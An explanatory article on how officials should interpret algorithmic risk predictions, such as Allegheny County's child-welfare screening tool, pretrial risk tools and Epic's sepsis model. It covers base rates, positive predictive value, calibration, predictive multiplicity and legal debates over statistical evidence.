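# Acting on algorithmic predictions in high-stakes decisions: evidence, competence and accountability

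## What a predictive model tells a decision-maker

Courts, hospitals, police forces and welfare agencies use predictive models to help their staff decide whom to detain, treat, arrest or investigate. A predictive model is a formula or computer program that uses recorded facts about a person to estimate whether something is true of them or will happen to them. This estimate is called a prediction, such as a 20% chance that a defendant will miss a court date. The judge, nurse, police officer or caseworker who receives the prediction then chooses an intervention, which is an action based on it, such as jailing a defendant before trial or visiting a family's home.

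These tools are widespread in the United States. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that over 60% of the population lives in places where courts use risk assessment tools before trial. It also gives examples from hospitals, child welfare, benefit-fraud detection and services for homeless people. Child protection is a convenient example of how such a tool works, because Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has published a good deal about the tool it has used since August 2016.

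### From a hotline call to a decision

When a teacher, doctor, relative or neighbour reports a worry about a child, the agency calls the report a referral. According to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), state staff sort the referrals, and the county must investigate every one that alleges abuse as state law defines it. A call screener decides whether to send an investigator for the rest, which mostly allege neglect.

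The screener records the allegation, works out who lives in the household and checks their names against the county's linked public records. The screener then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which does not use race as an input. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) lists the 126 variables that carried weight in the tool's second version. They include the number of referrals about the child in the past 90 days, the months a parent spent in the county jail over three years, and whether Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid for the child's delivery.

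The model uses these records to estimate the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. The software converts this probability, which the screener never sees, into a score (the number or band in which a model expresses a prediction) from 1 to 20. If there are several children, the screener sees only the highest score. In the second version, each score covered 5% of referrals, so a child who scored 20 was in the top 5% for predicted risk.

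A score of this sort is a rank, and the probability behind a given rank differs from place to place. In Allegheny's test data, around 55% of referrals with a score of 20 ended in removal within two years. Douglas County in Colorado has a tool with the same 1–20 scale, and there a score of 20 went with a 35% chance of removal and any score below 9 with less than 5%, according to Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*

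A threshold is the score or probability above which the system sends an alert or someone takes an action. Under the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) rules, a score of 18 to 20 with at least one child under 16 in the household produces an alert. The screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software defaults to an investigation. A score of 1 to 12 in a household where every child is at least seven produces a low-risk notice and a default against investigation. In cases between these two, the screener sees the number and gets no recommendation.

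Thresholds are policy choices, and they change. In 2019 the low-risk notice required a score below 11 and children aged 12 or over. A family with an eight-year-old and a score of 12 would have received no recommendation then, but in 2024 the default would have been not to investigate.

Supervisors can override either default, which means deciding against the model's recommendation. For example, a supervisor can close a referral that carried the high-risk notice. If the county investigates, the investigator visits the home and talks to teachers and relatives without seeing the score. The tool therefore directly affects only the decision whether to investigate.

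*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same chain in general form. A model takes a person's recorded inputs X and computes R(X) = E[Y | X], the expected value of the outcome Y for people with those inputs. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is its probability. A person is labelled "high-risk" if R(X) > t, where t is the threshold. Somebody then makes a decision D, which can change Y. The model only computes R(X), while an organisation chooses t and decides what the label triggers, such as paging a nurse in a hospital or adding a student to an adviser's list in a college.

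It also matters which outcome the model predicts. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, but the developers trained the model on court-ordered removal. Removal is a proxy, a recorded outcome that a model is trained to predict in place of the one that matters, as when arrest is used for crime. A removal depends on what investigators and judges do as well as on what happens to the child, and some harm goes unnoticed. The first version of the tool also used a worse proxy, repeat referral, which the county dropped partly because parents in custody disputes can generate repeated calls. Vaithianathan and colleagues checked the removal model against hospital records and found that the odds of a later injury visit were 1.73 times as high after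 a high-risk referral as after any other. This is evidence that the score is linked to harm, though fairly loosely.

### Forecasts, classifications and identity matches

The Allegheny score is a forecast, as are predictions of rearrest or future injury to a child. The official has to decide before anyone can check the forecast against what happens, and the decision may make that check impossible. For example, a defendant held in jail cannot miss a hearing, so nobody learns whether that defendant would have attended if released.

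A classification concerns a present state, such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a fraudulent benefit claim, or a gun in a camera image. The answer already exists, and a blood test, a bank statement or a second look at the video may settle it. Classifications can miss real cases or raise false alarms. Liu and colleagues report that in one outside evaluation the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital tool, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. It is sometimes unclear whether a prediction is a classification or a forecast. A sepsis alert may concern an infection already under way or one likely to turn dangerous in the next few hours, and the nurse needs to know which.

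Face recognition software looks for an identity match by comparing an image with stored photographs and returning the most similar ones, often with a similarity score. The score measures how alike two pictures look, not the probability that they show the same person. A search can return a closest face even when the right person is not in the database. Even a correct match only identifies a person and does not establish what they did.

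All of these reach the official in much the same form, as a number, a coloured band or a notice on a screen, so they are easy to confuse. For example, a "high-risk" label on a family is a forecast about the next two years, but a hurried reader can take it for a finding that abuse has occurred.

### Terms for accuracy and error

The results that Vaithianathan and colleagues report for the high-risk notice supply an example of each basic measure. The counts below convert their percentages into removals per 1,000 investigated referrals. (The running text of the same document gives slightly different percentages, so the counts are approximate.)

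| Term | Meaning | Example, per 1,000 investigated referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How common the predicted event is in the population being scored | 211 ended in a removal (21%) |
| False positive | An alert where there is no event | 125 drew the notice and no removal followed |
| False negative | An event for which there was no alert | 98 ended in removal without the notice |
| Sensitivity | The share of events that drew an alert | 113 of 211 removals (54%) |
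| Specificity | The share of non-events that drew no alert | 664 of 789 referrals without a removal (84%) |
| Positive predictive value | The share of alerts that turn out to be correct | 113 of 238 notices (48%) |

Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is the share of children removed by a court whom the tool had flagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged notices that were followed by removal. It is closer to the screener's task, which also starts with a notice, and it falls when removal is rarer. Because removal is the proxy, "false positive" covers any flagged child who stayed at home, including one who came to harm there.

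Base rates depend on the population and how long outcomes are tracked. Of the neglect-type referrals that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied, 5.4% ended in removal within three months, compared with 9.2% of those the county investigated.

Overall accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is a poor guide when the event is rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) give the standard example in *Man and Machine*, a review of risk assessment in criminal justice. If fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending will be right more than 95% of the time but useless. They also point out that lowering the threshold for a positive prediction catches more true cases but produces more false positives. Where to set the threshold is a question of values, because data can't determine how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime.

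The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case where the event occurs above one where it does not; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The second version of Allegheny's model had an AUC of 0.76, so it ranked a referral that ended in removal above one that did not about three times in four. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six American pretrial tools.

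A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives each of 100 people a 10% risk, about ten of them should have the event. A model can rank people well and still be badly calibrated, for example by doubling everyone's risk, and a judge who reads "40%" has no way of noticing the error. Few validation studies of criminal-justice tools report calibration.

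### What the model has to go on, and what the human has

Most officials use tools that are simpler than the term "AI" suggests. In a review of criminal justice, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most deployed tools appear to be conventional statistical scales. The Public Safety Assessment, used before trial, draws on nine factors. Its weights seem to come from a logistic regression (a standard formula for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome), rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring. The company behind COMPAS publishes little about how the tool works, but outside attempts to reconstruct it suggest a simple weighted sum. The LSI-R, widely used for sentencing and probation, dates from the 1990s and grew out of clinical psychology and criminology. They found only one deployed machine-learning system, a random forest (which combines the results of many decision trees) at Pennsylvania's parole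 board. There may well be others, since the search was not exhaustive and the literature is mostly American.

Allegheny's developers tried more complex methods and gained almost nothing. They chose a regression that discards weak predictors, which had an AUC of 0.760, against 0.763 for a random forest and 0.758 for another tree-based method. The regression was also easier to install and debug. An official can often read the whole formula of a model this simple and redo the sum by hand, though some simple formulas, such as COMPAS's, are secret.

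A predictive model, simple or complex, uses only recorded inputs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write its prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded data, and a human's prediction as g(X, U, ε). U stands for case facts that no database holds, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε stands for noise, which includes fatigue, a defendant's demeanour and anything vivid but uninformative.

Eiermann and colleagues transcribed Douglas County meetings in which caseworkers discussed 207 maltreatment reports, and the transcripts contain many examples of U. The county's model used 460 predictors, none of them from the current report. In one case, a child had been hurt in an altercation with their mother, and a caseworker said that without the family's earlier record the score "would be a 1". In another, the team thought the score reflected old allegations against a biological parent, although the child was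 now staying some nights with a new step-parent. Workers also knew whether a family already had a social worker and whether the person reporting was going through a divorce.

The workers gave these reasons for disagreeing with a score, but the study did not test whether the reasons were right. Several workers wrongly assumed that the tool counted parents' criminal records. Models also differ in what they leave out. The second version of Allegheny's model does include the type of allegation, but it records "physical altercation" only as a one or a zero, without the details of what happened.

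Evidence corroborates a model's prediction only if it supports the same conclusion and doesn't derive from the model or its inputs. A doctor's note of a fresh injury can corroborate a high Douglas County score, but a record of many earlier referrals cannot, because the score is already based on them.

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, gave an algorithm only defendants' mug shots and asked it to predict which of them judges would jail. The photographs accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions. This suggests that judges respond to defendants' faces, though few would list a face among their reasons. In the field trial reported in *Better Together?*, by Grimon and Mills (2025), children had fewer injuries when caseworkers could consult a score. Grimon and Mills argue that humans and algorithms can make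 up for each other's weaknesses. That requires the human to use facts the algorithm lacks. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without weighing other available evidence, prevents this, as when a screener orders an investigation on seeing the high-risk notice and never reads the report.

### What makes these decisions high-stakes

The interventions at issue are pretrial detention, investigation of a family and removal of a child, urgent medical treatment, suspension of a benefit or a fraud inquiry, and police stops or arrests. All are severe because they affect a person's liberty, health, income or family.

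High-stakes decisions are hard to reverse. A court can release a defendant after three weeks in jail, but it cannot give back that time or the job the defendant lost as a result. If an agency stops a benefit in error, it can repay the money, but the recipient may have lost their flat by then.

Most of these actions are also coercive. Defendants awaiting trial are legally innocent, but they can be detained without their consent. Even a child welfare investigation, the mildest of these steps, involves an uninvited visit from an agency that can ask a court to remove the child. Medical treatment is usually an exception because patients can generally refuse it, though a sepsis alert leaves little time for discussion.

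Doing nothing can also cause harm. If an agency dismisses a report about a child in danger, the abuse can continue, and sometimes the child dies. Grimon and Mills note that American agencies handle about four million calls a year, and social workers must choose within minutes which families to investigate.

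## Turning a score or alert into a probability

An alert rarely comes with the probability that it is correct. That probability, called the positive predictive value, depends on the tool's sensitivity and specificity and on the base rate among the people it scores. An official who has those figures can calculate it by hand, which is easier using numbers of people than percentages.

### The calculation in counts

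Suppose a benefits agency runs a fraud model on 10,000 claimants, of whom 100 (1%) are committing fraud. The model's sensitivity is 80%, so it flags 80 of the 100. Its specificity is 95%, so it also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest claimants, or 495 people. The agency gets 575 alerts, and 80 of them (14%) are correct.

The agency then runs the same model on 10,000 claims that its staff already find suspicious, where the base rate is 20%. Now 80% of the alerts are correct.

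| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People committing fraud | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 1,600 |
| False alerts | 495 | 400 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 14% | 80% |
| Fraud among people with no alert | 20 of 9,425 (0.2%) | 400 of 8,000 (5%) |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 92% |

The general formula is Bayes' rule:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

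Readers comfortable with odds can do this calculation more quickly. An alert multiplies the odds of the event by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), here 80% ÷ 5% = 16. Odds of 1 to 99 become 16 to 99, a probability of 14%, and odds of 1 to 4 become 16 to 4, a probability of 80%. The same reasoning applies to face searches, where a tiny error rate per comparison can still produce wrong matches if the database holds millions of photographs.

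The sum assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group, but they often differ. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model at three hospitals around Boston. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% of hospital stays against 0.7%). Only 14% of alerts were correct in the older group, compared with 23% in the younger, although the higher base rate alone would have made alerts for older patients more reliable. The model's specificity was much lower in the older group (68% against 99%). An official therefore needs error rates from people similar to the one in the case, as well as the right base rate.

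### What accuracy, AUC and "high risk" leave out

Overall accuracy can fall even when a larger share of alerts is correct. In the fraud example, accuracy falls from 95% to 92% while the share of correct alerts rises from 14% to 80%.

The AUC measures only ranking, so it leaves out the base rate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. These figures come from *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021), which reviewed 11 studies and called the tools' validity typically "good to excellent". On the field's usual scale, given in the R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes*, 0.64 counts as good and 0.71 as excellent, the top grade. A tool rated excellent can therefore rank more than a quarter of pairs in the wrong order.

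Tools used at sentencing have a wider range of AUCs. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 studies of 11 common tools. In the 16 studies with more than 500 participants and no tool developer among the authors, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. The LSI-R scored between 0.58 and 0.69. Small studies and developers' own studies tended to report better results, and 14 of the 16 large independent studies had a high risk of bias.

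At AUCs like these, few alerts are correct when the event is rare, and violent crime before trial is rare. In *The empirical case for pretrial risk assessment instruments*, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) put violent rearrest at typically less than 1% to 3% of released defendants. The imaginary fraud model ranks people better than any of these tools (its AUC would be about 0.88 or higher), yet six out of seven of its alerts were wrong at a 1% base rate. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin still favour the tools, arguing that they should be compared with a judge skimming a file for a few minutes, and that defence lawyers can use the low rates to argue for release. Both points are reasonable, but the second depends on someone in court knowing the rates.

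A "high risk" label doesn't show how likely the outcome is. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, judges receive scores from the Public Safety Assessment. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* analysed county data on defendants whom judges released between October 2017 and December 2018. About 1% of those the tool flagged for violence faced a new violent charge before trial, compared with 0.5% of those it did not flag. The flag did pick out a riskier group, but its members were still very unlikely to commit violence.

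The tool's general score for new crime also meant something different in Cook County. In the developers' data, 55% of released defendants with the top score were rearrested, while 24% of those with that score in Cook County faced new charges. Part of the gap may come from counting charges instead of arrests, and from judges detaining the people they considered most dangerous. Even so, a Cook County judge who relied on the developers' figure would probably have overestimated the risk by a wide margin.

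Readers supply their own numbers when a label gives none. In *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023) gave 309 judges and probation staff a description of a 15-year-old boy arrested for the first time, for simple assault. The researchers randomly varied whether the description rated his risk as low, moderate, high or very high. Participants estimated how likely he was to reoffend within a year and how likely they were to send him to a residential placement or recommend one. Their estimates of reoffending rose with the label, and those who gave higher estimates were more likely to choose placement. But the label had no simple, direct relationship with placement, and McPhee and colleagues concluded that participants interpreted the categories in their own ways. The researchers had excluded 221 people for failing attention checks, including 123 who did not correctly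 answer a question about the boy's risk level.

### Why calibration matters most

Someone deciding a single case needs to know what proportion of people with this score, in this place, went on to have the event. A calibrated model gives that figure directly. Positive predictive value is cruder because it averages over all alerts, from those just above the threshold to those far above it. A calibrated probability already includes the base rate, so applying Bayes' rule to it would count the base rate twice.

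Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gave every defendant the base rate would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a judge tell one defendant from another. A model can also distinguish well between higher-risk and lower-risk patients but be poorly calibrated. In *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis*, two versions of a model for family doctors had AUCs of 0.80 and 0.84 at a Dutch hospital, but 40–50% more patients had sepsis there than the models predicted.

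In criminal justice, only two of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed reported calibration, both for the Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. In the other, it predicted 1.3 times as many (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.96), a range that includes perfect calibration. For the remaining tools in the review, a judge has little basis for treating a stated percentage as the actual probability of reoffending.

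One common cause of bad calibration is a development sample in which the condition is more common than it is among the patients the model will be used on. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* describes a model built on 157 patients, 34% of whom had sepsis. Among emergency patients with suspected infection, the realistic figure is 5–15%, and the researchers warn that the model's probabilities are not meaningful there until it is recalibrated. By the odds method, a patient the model put at 50% would have only about an 18% chance of sepsis where the base rate is 10%, even if the model's figures were right in its own sample.

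An agency can check calibration by sorting its past cases by score and counting how many in each group had the predicted event. Many agencies lack the records to do this. *Evidence Over Imitation* (Bechtel, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2009 survey in which only 37% of American pretrial programmes could calculate a rearrest rate. It also points out that pretrial tools learn only from released defendants, who probably posed less risk than those judges detained. If an agency has no local figures, its staff can treat a score as a rough ranking but should not attach a percentage to it.

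### Sepsis alerts from 2021 to 2026

The Epic Sepsis Model has had more outside testing than most tools, and its measured performance depends heavily on what the evaluators count. In a 2021 evaluation, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the first version on records of 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases. It produced alerts on 6,971 stays, and 12% of those stays involved sepsis, so staff would need to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

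The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Singh explains the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to a hospital, but did not think its analysis was wrong. Other sites had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* gives a pooled AUC of 0.65 for the first version.

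The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a second Michigan study, of 77,000 adults, which measured how the model's accuracy varied with the timing of its predictions. The first version had an AUC of 0.87 when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs that doctors were already worried, such as tests and antibiotics. If so, a nurse who sees an alert after the doctor has ordered a culture learns little from it.

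Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It is built from decision trees, and a hospital can tune it to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems that had tuned it. For each system, they chose the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

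| Health system | Threshold needed (0–100) | Base rate | AUC | Correct alerts, whole stay | Correct alerts, next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 3% |
| Oregon | 29 | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 4% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 37 | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 5% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 35 | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 5% |

MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The same score also means different things in different hospitals. At these thresholds, a score of 20 would set off an alert only in Michigan.

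The last two columns differ because the whole-stay figure is based on each patient's first alert and whether sepsis followed at any point, while the 12-hour figure counts every score separately. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. The 12-hour figure is closer to a nurse's position when an alert appears, and by this measure staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

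The new version is still a clear improvement. It outperformed the old one at all four systems, and its AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But the study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so it could not count patients whose sepsis nobody treated. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still had the old one.

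Tuttle and colleagues tested the new version at the Boston hospitals without local tuning and found a larger gap between the two ways of counting. Counting per prediction instead of per patient lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.62 and the share of correct alerts from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. This is partly because, for patients who developed sepsis, the per-patient method ignores earlier false alarms and takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset, although staff on the ward cannot know at the time when those eight hours begin.

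### Suicide and self-harm

Suicide is rarer than sepsis, and the figures for predicting it are correspondingly worse. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the positive predictive value was 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm that led to hospital treatment. The models missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide.

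Some of the individual studies report far better results because of how researchers chose the participants. One study of 600 children in emergency departments reported a positive predictive value of 90%, but 47% of the children were self-harm cases, a higher base rate than any ordinary emergency department has.

Spittal and colleagues also calculated how often alerts would be correct from a model with a likelihood ratio of 10, about the best of their pooled results. For suicide within a year, 0.1% of alerts would be correct in the general population and 17% among people who had just had hospital treatment for self-harm. For repeated self-harm in the second group, 66% would be correct.

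The probability that an alert is correct depends on the period it covers as well as on the group. About 6.5% of patients harm themselves in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so in the first four weeks, when staff most need to know who is at risk. With a likelihood ratio of 20, which is higher than any of the pooled results, 58% of alerts would be correct over the year and 30% over the first four weeks.

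Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and that hospitals should assess the needs of every patient who has self-harmed. The underlying studies are weak (only three of the 53 had a low risk of bias), but the low base rate would remain a problem even with better studies.

### Reading bands, percentiles, intervals and words

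A band groups people with different risks, so the figure to ask for is the share of local people in that band who had the event within a stated period. That share is an average for the band. A family just inside the top band probably has a lower risk than the average, but a screener who sees only the band cannot tell that the family is near the cutoff.

A percentile gives a person's rank, which can be high even when the probability of the outcome is low. One study in the review by Spittal and colleagues covered patients aged 13 or older with mental health visits in the United States. The model put about 5% of the records in its top group, which accounted for 48% of the suicides in the following 90 days. That is a considerable concentration of risk, but only about 3 in 1,000 records in the group were followed by a suicide.

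An interval usually shows how far an estimate might move if researchers repeated the study on a similar sample. It doesn't show how much risk varies between people in the group, or what will happen elsewhere. In Michigan, the 95% interval for the share of sepsis alerts that were correct was a narrow 13–14%, but in Oregon the share was 26%. For suicide, the pooled estimate of 6% has an interval of 3–14%, so a doctor should give little weight to the difference between 5% and 8%.

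A language model (a program that generates text, such as ChatGPT) may summarise a file and describe an outcome as "likely". The official should first ask what event the word refers to, over what period, and what percentage it stands for. A percentage is less vague than "likely" but not necessarily calibrated. The official should then find out whether the number came from a tested prediction tool, a count of similar cases, or only the generated text. It also helps to know whether anyone has compared the system's earlier estimates with what happened, and whether the answer changes when someone enters the same file again. Without good answers to these questions, the official should disregard the word and start from the local base rate.

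### Reading errors in case files

These mistakes leave recognisable sentences in case notes. The examples below are invented, except for the claim about violence.

| Error | What the file says | What the figures support |
|---|---|---|
| Taking sensitivity for positive predictive value | "The model detects 80% of fraud, so there is an 80% chance that this claim is fraudulent." | 14%, if 1% of claimants commit fraud |
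| Taking a percentile for a probability | "95th percentile: 95% risk of suicide." | About 0.3% within 90 days, in the American study |
| Taking a score for a percentage | "Sepsis score 37, so a 37% risk." | Epic's 0–100 score is not a probability, and the risk depends on the hospital |
| Giving a relative risk without the base rate | "17 times more likely to commit violence." | 3% of flagged defendants, against 1% of all defendants |
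| Treating no alert as an all-clear | "No alert, sepsis ruled out." | At the thresholds Wong and colleagues used, 40% of sepsis cases had no alert |
| Leaving out the period | "Likely to self-harm after discharge." | The estimate may cover a year, with a much lower risk in the first month |

The claim about violence appeared in training materials for Kentucky's courts as a description of defendants with the Public Safety Assessment's violence flag. When The Appeal asked about it in 2019, a spokesperson for the courts called the figure a mistake and said they would correct it.

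## Why a high probability is not proof about a person

In Allegheny County's test data, a court-ordered removal followed 48% of high-risk notices. A screener can't tell from this figure whether a particular family belongs to the 48% or to the rest. A model learns from what happened to other people, so its prediction describes how often the event occurs among people with similar records. The prediction can indicate that the event is possible, or even likely, for this family, but it does not establish that the event has happened or will happen.

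This argument cannot rest only on the fact that predictions are sometimes wrong, because that would rule out nearly all evidence. Eyewitnesses and blood tests are sometimes wrong too, and courts and doctors act on them every day.

### One person, many groups

Everyone belongs to many groups, and the predicted event is more common in some than in others. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) gives the example of Karl, a student about to sit a statistics exam. One estimate of his risk of failing is the share of his other exams he has failed, and another is the share of other students who fail statistics. Suppose those figures are 10% and 50%. Both are correct, but each ignores the information behind the other. Combining them is possible but requires advanced mathematics.

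Adding detail about a person does not lead to one true probability. An insurer who wants to know whether a man called Sam will die within a year can look at the death rate among men of his age, then among those who also smoke, then among those who also exercise. The rate changes at each step and the group shrinks, until only Sam is left and there is no rate to calculate. Dawid sees little evidence that the rate would settle on one value before that point.

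Dawid gives an example from criminal justice. Researchers scanned the brains of released offenders during a test of impulse control and followed them for four years. Police rearrested 52% of those with low activity in one brain region and 31% of those with high activity. A man's estimated risk therefore depends partly on whether anyone has scanned him, although the scan does not change how he will behave.

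Good calibration doesn't settle the probability of an individual case either, because two well-calibrated forecasters can disagree about it. Suppose it rains every second day. A forecaster who says 50% every evening is well calibrated, and so is one who correctly alternates between 100% and 0%, but they disagree about every day. Dawid shows that stricter tests of calibration would leave essentially one correct probability for each body of information, but that probability would change with the information, and usually nobody could compute it.

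Dawid still considers group rates extremely useful in practice and suggests calling them "individualized" risks when someone applies them to one member of the group. A judge who hears that a defendant has a 20% risk should read that figure as the rate among people who share the few facts the model recorded.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Models built from the same recorded facts can have almost the same accuracy and still make conflicting predictions about the same person. This is called predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a constructed example with 100 people and four models. Each model is correct for 75 people, but any two models make different predictions for 50. Every one of the 100 people gets a "yes" from at least one model and a "no" from another.

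When two models that answer yes or no disagree about a person, one of them is wrong, so less accurate models can disagree about more people. If the best model has an error rate of R, and a rival's error rate is at most ε higher, they can disagree about no more than 2R + ε of the people. In the example, that limit is 2 × 25% = 50%, which the models reach. For a model that is wrong 30% of the time and a rival whose error rate is at most one percentage point higher, the limit is 61%.

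Marx and colleagues fitted simple models to a public dataset of defendants scored by COMPAS. A model only 1% less accurate than the best model made a different prediction from it for more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which near-best model the researchers chose.

Models that agree on every yes-or-no prediction can still give very different probabilities. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) gives an example in which two models, with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.89, assign the same case probabilities of 9.3% and 40.0%. The data were artificial and both models were badly calibrated, so the example shows that such differences can occur but not how often they do.

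More realistic figures come from Catalonia, where prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to inform decisions about parole and prison conditions. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used records of about 17,500 releases to build possible replacements. They found 78 models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two models gave the same prediction for 91% of people. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. The other 30% or so got conflicting predictions, and most of them were close to the cutoff.

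This is less disagreement than in the COMPAS data, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Marx and colleagues searched for any linear model within the accuracy limit that would change a person's prediction, while Singh and Castillo counted conflicts among the 78 models they had found. Singh and Castillo's models also had to meet extra conditions, such as that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a score.

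Agreement between models doesn't show that they are right. Models trained on the same records tend to make the same mistakes, and the Catalan models' errors largely overlapped. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found the same in medicine, where equally accurate models sometimes agreed on a wrong answer for a patient. For other patients, the prediction depended on the random number used to start the training.

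For prisoners whose predictions conflict, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest of the 78 scores, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with the average for single models of the same general type, this cut the false positive rate from 43% to 28% and raised the false negative rate from 17% to 31%. The policy therefore shifts much of the risk from uncertain predictions from prisoners to the public.

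*When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that a rule can be applied consistently and still be arbitrary, as when a coach picks runners by the colour of their shoes. A single risk model applies the same rule to everyone, and uses better criteria than shoe colour. But for a prisoner near the cutoff, the only explanation for a "high risk" label may be that the prison service installed this model rather than an equally good one.

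### Gatecrashers and blue buses

Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about whether a court should ever decide a case on statistics alone. In the best-known example, 1,000 people attended a stadium event and only ten bought tickets. John was there, and nothing else is known about him. The probability that he got in without paying is 99%, but few people think a court should convict him.

In a second example, a bus injures someone in an area where the Blue Bus Company runs 70% of the buses. Courts would usually refuse to hold the company liable on that figure alone, but they would accept an eyewitness who identified the bus as blue and who is right about 70% of the time. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) point out in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* that this difference is puzzling because the chance of a mistake is the same in both cases.

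The bus example comes from *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945). Betty Smith could say only that a bus had forced her off the road in Winthrop, Massachusetts. Rapid Transit was the only company with a licence to run buses on that route, but the trial judge would not let the jury consider her claim, and the state's highest court upheld the decision. Other courts have been more willing to rely on statistical evidence. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz*, a Michigan court ruled against Hertz over damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, on evidence that the company owned 90% of such trucks.

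Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, argues that a bare statistic lacks a causal connection with the fact in dispute. In Thomson's example, a cab causes an accident in a town where six cabs in ten are red and belong to Red Cab, and the rest are green. Testimony from a witness who saw a red cab would be better evidence than this ratio, because the cab's color would explain what the witness saw. Proof that Red Cab's drivers had been at a drunken party that evening would also help, because the party could explain the accident. The ratio neither results from the accident nor helps to explain it.

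Thomson accepts some statistical evidence about individuals. If an employer's workforce looks very different from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both that difference and the rejection of a particular applicant, so the statistics count as evidence about that applicant.

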